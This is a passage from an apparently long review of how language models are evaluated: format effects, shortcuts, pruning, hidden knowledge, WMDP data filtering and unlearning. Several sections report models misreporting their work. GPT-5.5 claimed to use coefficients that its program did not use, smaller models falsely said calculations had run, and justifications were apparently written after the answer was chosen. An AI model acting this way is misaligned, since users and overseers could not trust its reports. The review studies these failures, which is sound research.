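With the faulty answers still included, the gaps for these models were 30.8, 20.5 and 38.3 points, so wrong answer keys produced a large part of the apparent effect. A model that has to calculate its answer nearly always loses the point when the key is wrong, but a model that sees the options may still pick the keyed answer. The remaining gap of 12 to 27 points was measured on only three models, because Ran and colleagues took the other three models' multiple-choice scores from the original benchmark's reported results, which cover only the full set.

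This correction removes lucky guesses from the multiple-choice score, while Raman and colleagues add them to the free-response score, so the two methods give gaps of different sizes. For the model with 85% on multiple choice and 60% on free response, Ran and colleagues' method gives a gap of 80 − 60 = 20 points, while Raman and colleagues' gives 15. The gap of 12 to 27 points would be about 9 to 20 on Raman and colleagues' scale.

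Some of the gap might come from having to write a program. On a separate set of 436 problems, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash did about as well with a program as with ordinary written working, so the program requirement probably explains little of the gap for those two models. Ran and colleagues did not run that check on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The formats also differ on problems with several parts, because a model can earn the point by choosing the right letter even if it would have calculated one of the quantities wrongly.

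When a model's program gave an answer that was far off, the model often gave the same wrong number in its multiple-choice reply and then chose the closest option. In some replies, the model stated that its calculated value was not on the list. This kind of gain does not require reasoning training, because only Gemini 3.1 Pro ran with its reasoning setting on.

### Is elimination a kind of reasoning?

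Ruling out an option takes knowledge, and doctors and detectives do it too. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* gives this view some support. It classifies 180 pieces of reasoning from three models that saw only the answer options to school science questions. The models recalled facts, discarded false statements, noticed what some options had in common, or guessed the hidden question and answered it. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the meaning of the real one 83% of the time if it then chose the correct option, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

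Models also used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but those cues were linked with wrong answers. In one case, the researchers showed that a cue had affected the model's choice. The hidden question asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a car engine because the other options, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini chose the glass bottle.

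Some of the points a model gains from seeing the options are legitimate, but they may not predict how well it answers open questions. Elimination works in an exam because the right answer is guaranteed to be on the list, and an open question comes with no list. The model can generate its own candidates and rule them out, as doctors often do, but the right answer has to be among them. Free-response questions test whether the model can produce the right answer, a step that multiple choice skips. If the real task is to choose among a few given treatments, a multiple-choice test is closer to what the user needs, ideally with some questions where none of the treatments is suitable.

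When a model's answer isn't among the options, picking the nearest value is much harder to defend. A careful student would look for the mistake, and a model that did the same would be using the options to check its work. A model that just picks the closest number leaves the error uncorrected, and an engineer who needed the number would get the wrong one.

### Correct answers from unsound steps

Even when a question lists no answer options, a correct final answer doesn't show that a model reasoned its way to it. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for shortcuts, where a model guessed, searched or recalled an answer instead of deriving it. They collected 3,528 solutions from eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and had a panel of up to three models judge each one. Among the answers marked correct, the panel found a shortcut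 in 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 44.1% of GPT-4.1's, with the other models in between. The study did not count ruling out listed options as a shortcut.

These percentages are rough. On 293 solutions labelled by experts, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. Whether they are lower bounds depends on how common shortcuts are. With the same error rates, if a model took shortcuts in 20% of its solutions, the panel would flag about 26%. It would undercount shortcuts only if they appeared in more than roughly 30% of solutions. False alarms may be rarer on easier problems, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to textbook questions.

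Experts can also disagree about what a problem is meant to test. In one of the paper's examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby primes until their product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut that replaces the intended number theory. But the solution is sound even if it may have avoided the intended method, because a number has only one factorisation into primes and the match therefore proves that the answer is right.

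Ren and colleagues got a stronger result when they told three models not to take shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and free of flagged shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. So more than half of the lost points came from solutions that the panel would have rejected anyway.

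A final answer can also make a model seem to know less than it does. In Ran and colleagues' tests, models had to calculate how fast water vapour flows near a cloud droplet. Several wrote the correct law, including its minus sign, but got the answer wrong because they reported only the size of the flow. Someone reading only the final number would conclude that the models didn't know the law.

### Can the written reasoning be trusted?

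A model's chain of thought may not reflect how it reached its answer, so reading it may not be enough to check the steps. *Right Answer, Wrong Reasoning* (2026), a research summary from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), compares this to a student who already knows the answer and works backwards to justify it. The steps look convincing, and a marker can't tell from the page that the student started from the answer.

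Some of these mismatches are visible in the programs that models write. One of Ran and colleagues' problems asked how smoke spreads on an overcast night and specified which set of coefficients to use. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 wrote that it had used them, but its program contained a different set. The researchers also found ten replies, all from smaller models, that falsely stated calculations had been run.

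*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* reports three checks on the reasoning it analyses. Models usually gave the same answer with and without reasoning. GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its reasoning more than 90% of the time. When a cue, such as a duplicate option, was planted in the options, the reasoning mentioned it. GPT-5 could also make correct predictions if a model had picked its answer first and written a good justification afterwards, so the paper treats the reasoning only as soft evidence.

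A tester can avoid relying on the chain of thought by changing the problem. Ran and colleagues took problems that have a standard method and altered one condition so that the method no longer applied, for example by pushing an approximation outside its valid range. Before running the models, they calculated the wrong number the standard method would give. The weakest of nine model configurations failed 36% of the altered problems whose original versions it could solve, and the strongest failed 3%. In the clearest case, seven of the nine returned exactly the predicted wrong number. A tester can tell from that number which method a model used, which is often impossible with a wrong letter on a multiple-choice test.

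## Pruned models that pick the right answer but do not produce it

Developers also use multiple-choice scores to check a model after they shrink it. One way to shrink a model is pruning, which sets some of its weights (the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs) to zero. A computer can then store less and, if the zeros fall in a regular pattern, skip some of the arithmetic. The scoring method can change conclusions about models stored with fewer bits. It also matters for pruned models, which may still rank the right answer above the listed alternatives but write something else when asked.

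### How pruning works and how developers check it

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced a method called Wanda, which gives each weight a score:

score = size of the weight × typical size of its input

A weight of 0.1 whose input is usually around 50 adds about 5 to the result, while a weight of 2 whose input is usually around 1 adds about 2. Wanda therefore removes the second weight, although it is larger. To find the typical inputs, the developer runs the model on a small sample of text. Wanda then removes the weights that add the least, often half of all the weights, without retraining.

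As evidence for the method, Sun and colleagues reported average accuracy on seven tasks in which a model chooses among given answers. Removing half the weights lowered LLaMA-65B's average only from 67.0% to 66.7%, though the much smaller LLaMA-7B fell from 60.0% to 54.2%. They also reported perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss on ordinary text, so lower is better. LLaMA-65B's perplexity rose from 3.56 to 4.57, so it had become clearly worse at predicting text even though its accuracy on the seven tasks hardly changed.

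Von Rad, Cao and Geiger write in *UNICOMP* that much of the research on compression relies on these two kinds of test. They used Wanda to remove half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. The pruned model kept an average of 84% of its scores on knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU and ARC, but only 25% of its score on GSM8K, where it has to write out solutions to maths problems.

Even the 84% overstates what pruning preserved, because a model that only guesses would still keep part of its score. The pruned model's MMLU score fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, which is 66% of the original score but only 43% of the part above chance. Its GPQA Diamond score fell from 33.3% to 23.3%, which counts as keeping 70% even though it is slightly worse than guessing.

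### The same questions before and after pruning

Maths problems differ from MMLU questions in more than format, so these figures can't isolate the effect of format. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, therefore asked a model the same questions in three formats. They used Wanda to prune half the weights of Qwen3-8B, then tested it on 200 questions in each of nine languages from TyDiQA, a question-answering benchmark.

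The prompt always included a passage, so the model had to find the answer in the text rather than remember it. The last column below gives the average loss from pruning as a share of the accuracy the model could have lost in that format.

| Format | How the model answers | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Writes a short answer | 0.21 |
| Free response with options shown | Sees the right answer and three distractors, then writes | 0.10 |
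| Option-text scoring | The tester compares the probabilities of the four answers | 0.05 |

This correction for headroom matters because the formats start from very different scores. Option-text accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%. If guessing gets 25%, the model could lose 65 points before reaching chance, and it lost 3.2, or about 5% of them. In free response it started at about 47%, so a drop of even a few points would be a larger share of what it could lose.

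Wen and colleagues then took the questions that the intact model had answered correctly in both free response and option-text scoring. They counted how often the pruned model wrote a wrong answer but still gave the right option the highest score. This happened on 12% of the questions in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. The pruned model failed few questions in both formats. If it had been guessing among the options, it would also have picked the wrong option on about three quarters of the questions it could no longer answer in writing.

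Some of each share is probably ordinary instability. In English, pruning lowered free-response accuracy by just 1.1 points overall. If the questions that the intact model got right both ways made up at least a tenth of the total, losing 12% of them would alone have lowered accuracy by more than 1.1 points, so the pruned model must have gained on other questions. Those gains don't appear in the shares, which cover only questions the intact model got right. The 21.3-point fall in free-response accuracy in Swahili is much better evidence of real damage.

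Results may differ between languages partly because Wanda measured the typical inputs on English text. Using text in several languages instead improved the pruned model's scores in both formats but left the gap between them at about 44 points.

### Where the right answer went

A completion probe can show how close the pruned model came to writing the right answer. Like the test built from specialist papers, it uses a rank, in this case the rank of the right answer's first token among the 151,936 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary. The median rank was 3.5 on questions where the pruned model picked the right answer but did not write it, compared with 17 on questions that even the intact model had got wrong.

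Wen and colleagues use one example to show that pruning lowers an answer's rank without erasing the answer. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". In the pruned model, the first token of the reference answer still ranked third, and the right option still ranked first under option-text scoring.

This example is awkward because 1427 is in the 15th century, so the pruned model's answer was vaguer than the reference, and the marking program counted it as wrong because it didn't contain the reference wording. The rank is also weak evidence here, because the first word of "Around 1427" is "Around", which could equally begin "Around 1500". A first token's rank is most informative when that token separates the right answer from the wrong ones, as "Canberra" does from "Sydney". The rank also doesn't show how probable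 the token was, since a token in third place might have a probability of 20% or 0.01%.

Wen and colleagues also looked for complete answers to 100 of the 200 questions in each language, both by beam search and by drawing ten samples. At each step, beam search extends the five most probable partial answers and keeps the five most probable results. It can find an answer whose first token was only the third most probable, if the rest of the answer is probable enough.

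| | Intact | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer right | 46.9% | 37.8% |
| Right answer somewhere in ten samples | 57.0% | 56.3% |

Pruning lowered greedy accuracy by 9.1 points and beam search accuracy by 2.9 points, but it lowered the share of questions with a right answer in at least one sample by only 0.7 points. When greedy decoding failed, the pruned model was more likely than the intact one to produce the right answer in ten samples (about 31% of questions versus 20%).

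But these near misses are less impressive because the passage contains the answer. Suppose it mentions three dates, and pruning has destroyed the model's ability to tell which one answers the question. If the model picks a date at random on each try, it has a one in three chance of being right on a single try and a 98% chance of being right at least once in ten, even though it has lost the skill that the question tests.

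Bengali doesn't fit the account of demotion well. It had the largest share of recognition-only questions, yet ten samples recovered only 12% of the pruned model's greedy failures, compared with 59% in Swahili. Wen and colleagues accept that more of the loss may be real in some languages, and suggest that how the model splits those languages into tokens contributes.

### Harder distractors, a worked example and smaller models

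The distractors were right answers to other questions in the same language. To make them harder, Wen and colleagues chose the three spelled most like the right answer. With these distractors, pruning lowered option-text accuracy from 85.0% to 82.1%, about the same loss as before, and the average recognition-only share changed little, from 27.2% to 26.5%.

This removes one easy clue but leaves a larger one, which is whether an option appears in the passage. An answer to another question is unlikely to appear there, however similar its spelling, so a model could score well by choosing whichever option it had just read. A harder test would include the wrong answer that the pruned model itself had written. When that answer is missing, the model can choose correctly despite having written something wrong, as in the Sydney and Hobart example.

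One worked example in the prompt had a large effect in most languages. The table gives the difference in free-response accuracy between the intact and pruned models.

| Language | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 12.5 points | 1.0 |
| Russian | 14.0 points | 3.5 |
| Swahili | 23.5 points | 5.5 |
| Bengali | 10.0 points | 7.5 |

A single example about a different passage can't supply the missing answers, so most of the ability must have survived pruning in Arabic, Russian and Swahili. The example may have helped the model choose the right answer, or it may have shown the model how long and precise an answer should be, which would have been enough to fix the Azores reply.

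Two other models also produced many recognition-only failures, with shares of 38.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 49.6% for Phi-3-mini. In the Qwen3 family, only the 8B and 14B models clearly kept the ability to recognize the right answer while losing the ability to produce it. In the smaller Qwen3 models, pruning damaged option-text scores at least as much as free response, so the models no longer scored the right answer highest even among four candidates. Size can't fully explain this difference, since Phi-3-mini is smaller than both the 8B and 14B models.

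### When the model can no longer write

Harsher pruning can cause failures that changing the decoding method would not fix. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight whole attention layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. Attention layers let a model draw on earlier tokens. The model's average on five multiple-choice tasks went from 69.3% to 69.8%, while its average on five writing tasks fell from 22.3% to 13.2%. Removing eight layers of another type left averages of 64.3% on the multiple-choice tasks and 0.8% on the writing tasks. A Qwen model pruned this way began solving an arithmetic problem about hair clips and trailed off into "your a year and your and your".

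He et al. point to two causes. Turning a model's raw scores into probabilities over the whole vocabulary magnifies small disturbances, but the order of a few option letters tends to stay the same despite them. A written answer also requires many decisions instead of the single one in a choice task, so an early slip can spoil everything after it.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that further training restored choice scores more readily than written reasoning, and that losses in arithmetic and syntax persisted. An earlier study, *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* (Hoang, Cho and colleagues, 2023), was less conclusive about whether compression erases knowledge or only makes it harder to retrieve. It favoured the second explanation because trained prompts repaired models about as well as added weights did. But the best repair gained only about 1 point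 for models stored with fewer bits and 0.4 for pruned ones, so most of the loss remained.

### Answers that a model ranks first but almost never writes

TyDiQA supplied the answer in the passage. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested memory instead, with about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They used three intact models with 8 to 9 billion parameters or slightly fewer, drew 1,000 answers to each question, and added the right answer if it had not come up. Their measure of knowledge is

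K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

Gekhman and colleagues compared several ways of ranking the answers. Two used the probability that the model would write each answer, one with a correction for length and one without. Another asked the model whether an answer was correct and used the probability of "True". The last used a simple classifier, trained on answers to other questions, that takes the model's hidden state as input. The hidden state is the list of numbers the model computes internally while processing a question and an answer.

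For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones made eight pairs. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. "Volvo" ranked above the other three wrong answers, but "Volvo Buses" ranked above none, so K was 3/8. Scoring answers by the probability of "True" raised K to 5/8, and the hidden-state classifier ranked all eight pairs correctly.

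The classifier's K averaged 40% higher than that of the best method using output probabilities across the three models. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote the right answer in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge.

Every sample was wrong on 56% of the questions, and the 9% amounts to about 16% of those. A random ranking would put the right answer first that often if there were about five different wrong answers, but only 1% of the time if there were a hundred. The result is therefore strong for questions with many different wrong answers and weak for those with few. In the Volvo example, a random order would put both right answers on top once in 15 tries. The classifier could also have relied on the word that both right answers share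 with the question, and it gave even "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465 of being correct.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) question how much of such knowledge is hidden. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A classifier that read the model's hidden states scored a valid conclusion higher than an invalid one in 96% of possible pairs. Comparing the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" did so in 89%, and in an 8B model the two methods reached 99% and 98%. Counting a "yes" only when its score led by a larger margin raised the small model's accuracy from 50% to 81%.

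That repair can't account for the findings in *Inside-Out*, because a general bias towards "yes" doesn't affect the order of the answers to one question. Another of Villuri and colleagues' results is a more serious challenge to those findings. When models wrote their own answers, a classifier using ten visible features of the text matched or beat those using hidden states. A classifier that does well may therefore have learned what right answers tend to look like. Gekhman and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing answers to the same question, but their case would be stronger if a classifier given only the text had failed.

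### Finding an answer and selecting it

A user who gets 1,000 answers still has to pick one. Gekhman and colleagues measured how often different ways of picking gave the right answer, averaged over their three models:

| Way of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0% |
| Most probable sample | 22.3% |
| Hidden-state classifier | 23.7% |
| Hidden-state classifier, right answer added to the list | 32.0% |
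| Someone who already knows the answer | 44.3% |

The samples contained a right answer for 44.3% of questions, but the best method that wasn't given the right answer found it for only 23.7%. Most of the difference may come from lucky guesses, which nothing in the model marks as better than unlucky ones. The classifier also picked the right answer far more often when the researchers added it to the list, so for some questions the difficulty was generating the right answer.

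Coverage is the share of questions with at least one right sample. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that coverage doesn't require knowing which sample is right, and that it keeps rising towards 100% with more samples on questions where the model can reach the right answer at all. The accuracy of voting can fall with more samples. In the invented Canberra example, ten draws almost always include the right answer, but Sydney is slightly more probable and would win a vote over 1,000 draws about 97% of the time.

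Hard geometry problems show a similar gap. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), samples contained the right answer to 79% of 186 problems that greedy decoding had missed. Yet on the harder of two problem sets, the selection method the paper tested closed only 12.5% of the gap between majority voting and perfect selection. Having the right answer among the samples is more useful when answers are easy to check, for instance when a program can test each one, than when they have to be looked up, as with the maker of a bus.

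### What "knows" should mean

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) propose separate words for these cases. A model "encodes" a fact if it can supply the fact in the setting where it probably learned it. To test this, they give the model a Wikipedia text that stops just before the fact, or the same text followed by a question. A model "knows" the fact if it can also answer four questions without that text, two of them in the reverse direction. For example, one question might be "Where did Oasis play its first concert?" and its reverse "Which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club?" To pass an item, the model must get more than half of its gradable answers right.

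On 2,150 facts, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98%, but failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning first. Part of that gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%, even though no format was harder than another. The real effect is smaller because tests about the same fact are not independent, but it still makes the reported percentages hard to interpret.

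The comparison between directions avoids this problem. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. With options to choose from, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and for nine they were easier. So the models had learned the link in both directions but could not always recall it in reverse without options. When models trained to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they encoded but could not otherwise recall. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

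People use "know" loosely when someone recognizes an answer they couldn't recall. A person who can't name an actor but immediately picks the name from a list knew it in some sense, though not well enough to win a quiz. Saying that a model knows an answer is clear only if we also state what help it had and what score guessing would get with the same help. Picking the right answer from four unrelated options is a low standard. Ranking it above every mistake the model is inclined to make is a much higher one, but if only a specially trained classifier can do that ranking, people who talk to the model can't get the information even though it is in the model.

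A model that fails to produce the right answer under greedy decoding may still have the knowledge, as was already clear from the arguments over GPT-3. But the failure does show that most users wouldn't get the right answer, since they read one reply and have no answer key. A developer who prunes a model for Swahili speakers should have it write answers in Swahili, and have someone read them.

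## Testing whether filtered training data removed hazardous knowledge

Developers want models to contain as little knowledge as possible about a few subjects, such as the parts of biology that could help someone build a weapon. One approach is to delete documents on those subjects before training, but developers then need evidence that the knowledge is missing. A wrong answer is weak evidence, because models often fail to produce knowledge they contain. A right answer to a multiple-choice question may only mean that the options contained clues.

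O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) faced both problems in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, including one on unfiltered text. The strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 specialist terms, which removed 8% to 9% of documents. The weak filter added a classifier, which reviewed the flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens and kept some of them.

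### A stand-in for dangerous knowledge

A public test of dangerous knowledge would spread that knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore had specialists write four-option questions about material that is a precursor to, closely related to or part of the dangerous knowledge. They dropped any question that experts considered sensitive. The biology part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), called WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions in the version O'Brien and colleagues used, on subjects such as virology and the history of biological weapons. Developers still use it, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 78% to 86% for four open models.

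To check whether the public questions could stand in for more sensitive ones, Li and colleagues kept 122 sensitive biology questions private. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. This supports using the public questions as a stand-in, but if the answer options in both sets contain clues to the correct answer, those clues could raise both scores.

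Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help someone do harm, but that one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Their claim about low scores holds only if the model could have shown its knowledge in the test's format.

### Questions that the options give away

Always choosing the longest option gets 46% on WMDP-Bio. To find the guessable questions, O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.7% right, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 probably didn't get its score by memorising answers, since its training data reportedly ends before WMDP came out. O'Brien and colleagues then removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly. If the three models had guessed independently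 at random, they would all have been right on only about 20. The remaining 868 questions form the robust subset.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable | 868 robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

On the full test, both filtered models score below the 46% that anyone can get by picking the longest option. Their results are therefore not evidence that they still know any of the biology, even though the scores look high enough to suggest they know a fair amount.

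The robust subset, which drops almost a third of the questions, only partly fixes this. On the full test, the filtered models kept 54% and 58% of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. On the robust subset they kept 53% and 49%, which made the filtering look only slightly more complete.

One reason is that a question stayed in the robust set if any one of the three models missed it. The published totals imply that, without seeing the question, Llama 3.3 still picked the right option on 291 of the 868 robust questions (33.5%), and the other two models did so on 29% and 27%. Llama 3.3's score is about the same as the filtered models' score when they were shown the question.

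The guessable questions also seem to test some knowledge. Filtering lowered scores on them by 17 to 24 points, and on the robust questions by about 9. If exam technique alone were enough to answer the guessable questions, filtering out biology papers should have made little difference. When the question is hidden, a model can pick the right option by recognising a true statement or by choosing the longest one, and its score doesn't distinguish the two.

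### Hiding the options

O'Brien and colleagues also made a completion version, which they call Verified Cloze. They had OpenAI's reasoning model o3 read each question with its options and decide whether it made sense without them. This removed 197 questions that referred to the list ("Which of the following"), had options that referred to each other ("all of the above"), or could not be answered without the choices. The remaining 1,076 probably include many of the guessable questions, since the selection started from the full test.

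O'Brien and colleagues used option-text scoring with division by length, so the model couldn't choose an option because it looked different from the rest. The unfiltered model scored 36.3% on this version, the strong-filter model 24.4% and the weak-filter model 26.8%. Two models with other filter combinations scored 25.2% and 25.7%. With 1,076 questions, the margin of error around the 25% expected from guessing is about 2.6 points, so none of the four filtered models did detectably better than guessing. When the options were shown, the same models had appeared to keep about half of the knowledge.

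The completion version appears to miss a good deal of knowledge, so a score at chance may not show that a model lacks it. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% on the full multiple-choice test but 46.3% on the completion version. Gemma 3 4B beat O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model by 9 points on the robust questions, but the two were level on completions.

Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the filtered models' results, though. The unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance on the robust questions and 11 points above chance on completions. At the same ratio, the filtered models, which scored 9 or 10 points above chance on the robust questions, should have scored about 6 points above chance on completions, or about 31%. They scored 24% to 27%. This rough calculation suggests that most of the filtered models' remaining ability helped only when they could see the answer options.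 That ability could be skill at spotting clues, or knowledge too weak to favour the right answer without the options.

The test format also affects which safeguard looks more effective. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on the unwanted subject. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did, but lowered completion scores slightly less.

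### Ignorance or an unfamiliar format?

A multiple-choice test can also overstate how much knowledge a filter removed. A filter aimed at biology may delete exam papers and practice questions too, and a model that has rarely seen lettered tests could fail one because the format is unfamiliar. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed on MMLU that practice with the format can raise a model's score without adding knowledge of the subject.

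O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by training the unfiltered and weak-filter models further on 98,764 multiple-choice items from MMLU's training data, after removing any that contained blocked terms.

| Model | Robust score before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.6% | 45.6% |
| Weak filter | 33.9% | 35.8% |

(The unfiltered model's first score differs slightly from the one in the earlier table, as it does between tables in the paper.) Both models gained about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed just under 10 points. Both also lost 2 to 3 points on MMLU, so they had apparently already learned the multiple-choice format. Their original training had included over 8 billion tokens of instruction-style text, much of it multiple-choice.

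This is good evidence that the lower multiple-choice score reflects missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues did not report the same check for the completion version or for the strong filter. HellaSwag partly substitutes for the missing checks, since testers usually score it by option text. All the filtered models scored between 55% and 56% on it, as did the unfiltered model, so filtering had not damaged their general ability to rank continuations.

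A second filtering study, Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), shows why a multiple-choice score at chance can be misleading. The study used ordinary medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole medical documents with removing only the medical tokens within documents. With either filter, the largest models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and option-text scoring showed a similar pattern.

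Written answers to common health questions showed a much clearer difference between the filters than the exams did. Claude Sonnet 4 judged answers from the token-filtered models correct at most a tenth as often as those from an unfiltered model, while document filtering had a milder effect. The document-filtered model had apparently kept some medical knowledge that the exams did not reveal. The question format may not fully explain this result, because questions people type into a search engine are also easier than licensing exam questions. A model with only basic medical knowledge might answer some of the search questions but none of the exam questions.

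Rathi and Radford also measured loss on medical text, but they warn that this measure favours one of their methods. That method directly stops the model from learning to predict medical tokens, so the loss on those tokens will rise even if the model gets no worse at answering questions.

### Supplied facts and practical ability

Both versions of WMDP-Bio measure only what a model has stored. O'Brien and colleagues separately tested whether models could use information supplied in the prompt, with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, so a filtered model connected to a search engine could still explain what it finds. They point out that this may add little danger, since a person could use the same search engine without the model.

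Neither version of the test lets a model reason in writing before it answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless documents that pass a filter. If they can, a model might work out a fact it never read, and neither version would detect this.

The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that WMDP measures how well models answer questions about hazardous knowledge, not harmful action. O'Brien and colleagues accept this, and mention that a real project might also require interpreting images and using tools. Their models had no formal instruction training and could not have acted as agents, whether or not their training data was filtered.

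### Removing knowledge from a trained model

Researchers who use WMDP to test removal are mostly studying unlearning, which alters a trained model to remove some piece of knowledge. Because the model once learned the material, a low score could mean that unlearning erased the knowledge or only blocked the usual way of retrieving it. *SoK* (2025), another survey, points out that a model may fail to write a supposedly forgotten answer and still give it a high probability.

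Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*. They scored the resulting models on WMDP by multiple choice and by written answers, using a second model to judge whether each written answer implied the reference answer. The table shows two of the methods. NPO trains the model to give unwanted text a lower probability, and RMU pushes the model's internal activity on such text in a random direction.

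| Model | Multiple choice | Written answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 70% |
| After NPO | 28% | 2% |
| After RMU | 27% | 16% |

On multiple-choice questions, both methods seem to have removed nearly all the hazardous knowledge. The written answers suggest that RMU left some of it in place. NPO looks better on written answers, but in the paper's example the model just repeated a meaningless fragment, and NPO also damaged the ability to follow instructions and solve maths problems much more than RMU did. A model that can't write sentences will fail any free-response test, so NPO's 2% on this one doesn't show that it removed the knowledge selectively. Fan and colleagues recommend also testing written answers on unrelated tasks.

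The written test may not be purely free-response. In the same example, the original model's written answer begins with an option letter, so the prompt apparently still listed the options.

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared three definitions of success on WMDP questions. They measured how much extra text a model needed to answer correctly, and counted a success if a short addition was enough.

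| What counts as a right answer | Effect of unlearning on the success rate |
|---|---|
| The right letter is the most probable of the four | Slightly lower after NPO and RMU |
| The right letter is the most probable of all tokens | Much lower after both |
| The model writes out the right option | Lower after RMU on biology, often higher after NPO |

The difference between the first two rows suggests that unlearning mainly stopped the models from replying with a letter. The models still often favoured the right letter among the four. A tester who used only the second definition would conclude that both methods worked well.

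Testers also try to recover removed knowledge by adding specially chosen text to the prompt or by training the model a little more. If the score goes up, they conclude that the model still had the knowledge. Feng and colleagues object that these procedures can supply the answers. In one such test, adding a 100-token string raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio to about 54% when the model chose a letter, but to only 26% when it had to write the answer. A string of that length can carry about 1,500 bits. Since two bits can specify one of four letters, the string could in principle encode the answers to more than half the test. This is an upper limit and doesn't show that the string contained any answers.

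Their experiment with invented authors is more convincing. They took a model released before these authors were invented and trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of them. Its accuracy then rose on questions about the others, whom it could not have known, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions or options were written. In a test of removal, the tester would mistake the same rise for knowledge coming back and conclude that unlearning had failed.

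Feng and colleagues recommend reporting how much a model reveals in each format. *K-Bench* (2026) similarly criticizes the standard benchmarks for checking only one kind of output and treating unlearning as successful once that output no longer reveals the removed knowledge. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) supplement WMDP with deliberate attempts to extract the removed material and harmless questions close in meaning to it. The harmless questions can show when a method removes too much. For instance, Li and colleagues' own unlearning method brought WMDP-Bio scores close to chance but also greatly lowered scores on MMLU's virology questions.

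## Measuring whether a model knows what it does not know

A model trained without biology papers still picks a letter when given a biology question with four options. The letter doesn't show whether the model knew the answer or guessed, which a user would want to know. Testers therefore assign each answer a confidence, an estimate of the chance that it is right, and compare these estimates with the results.

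### Calibration and its error measure

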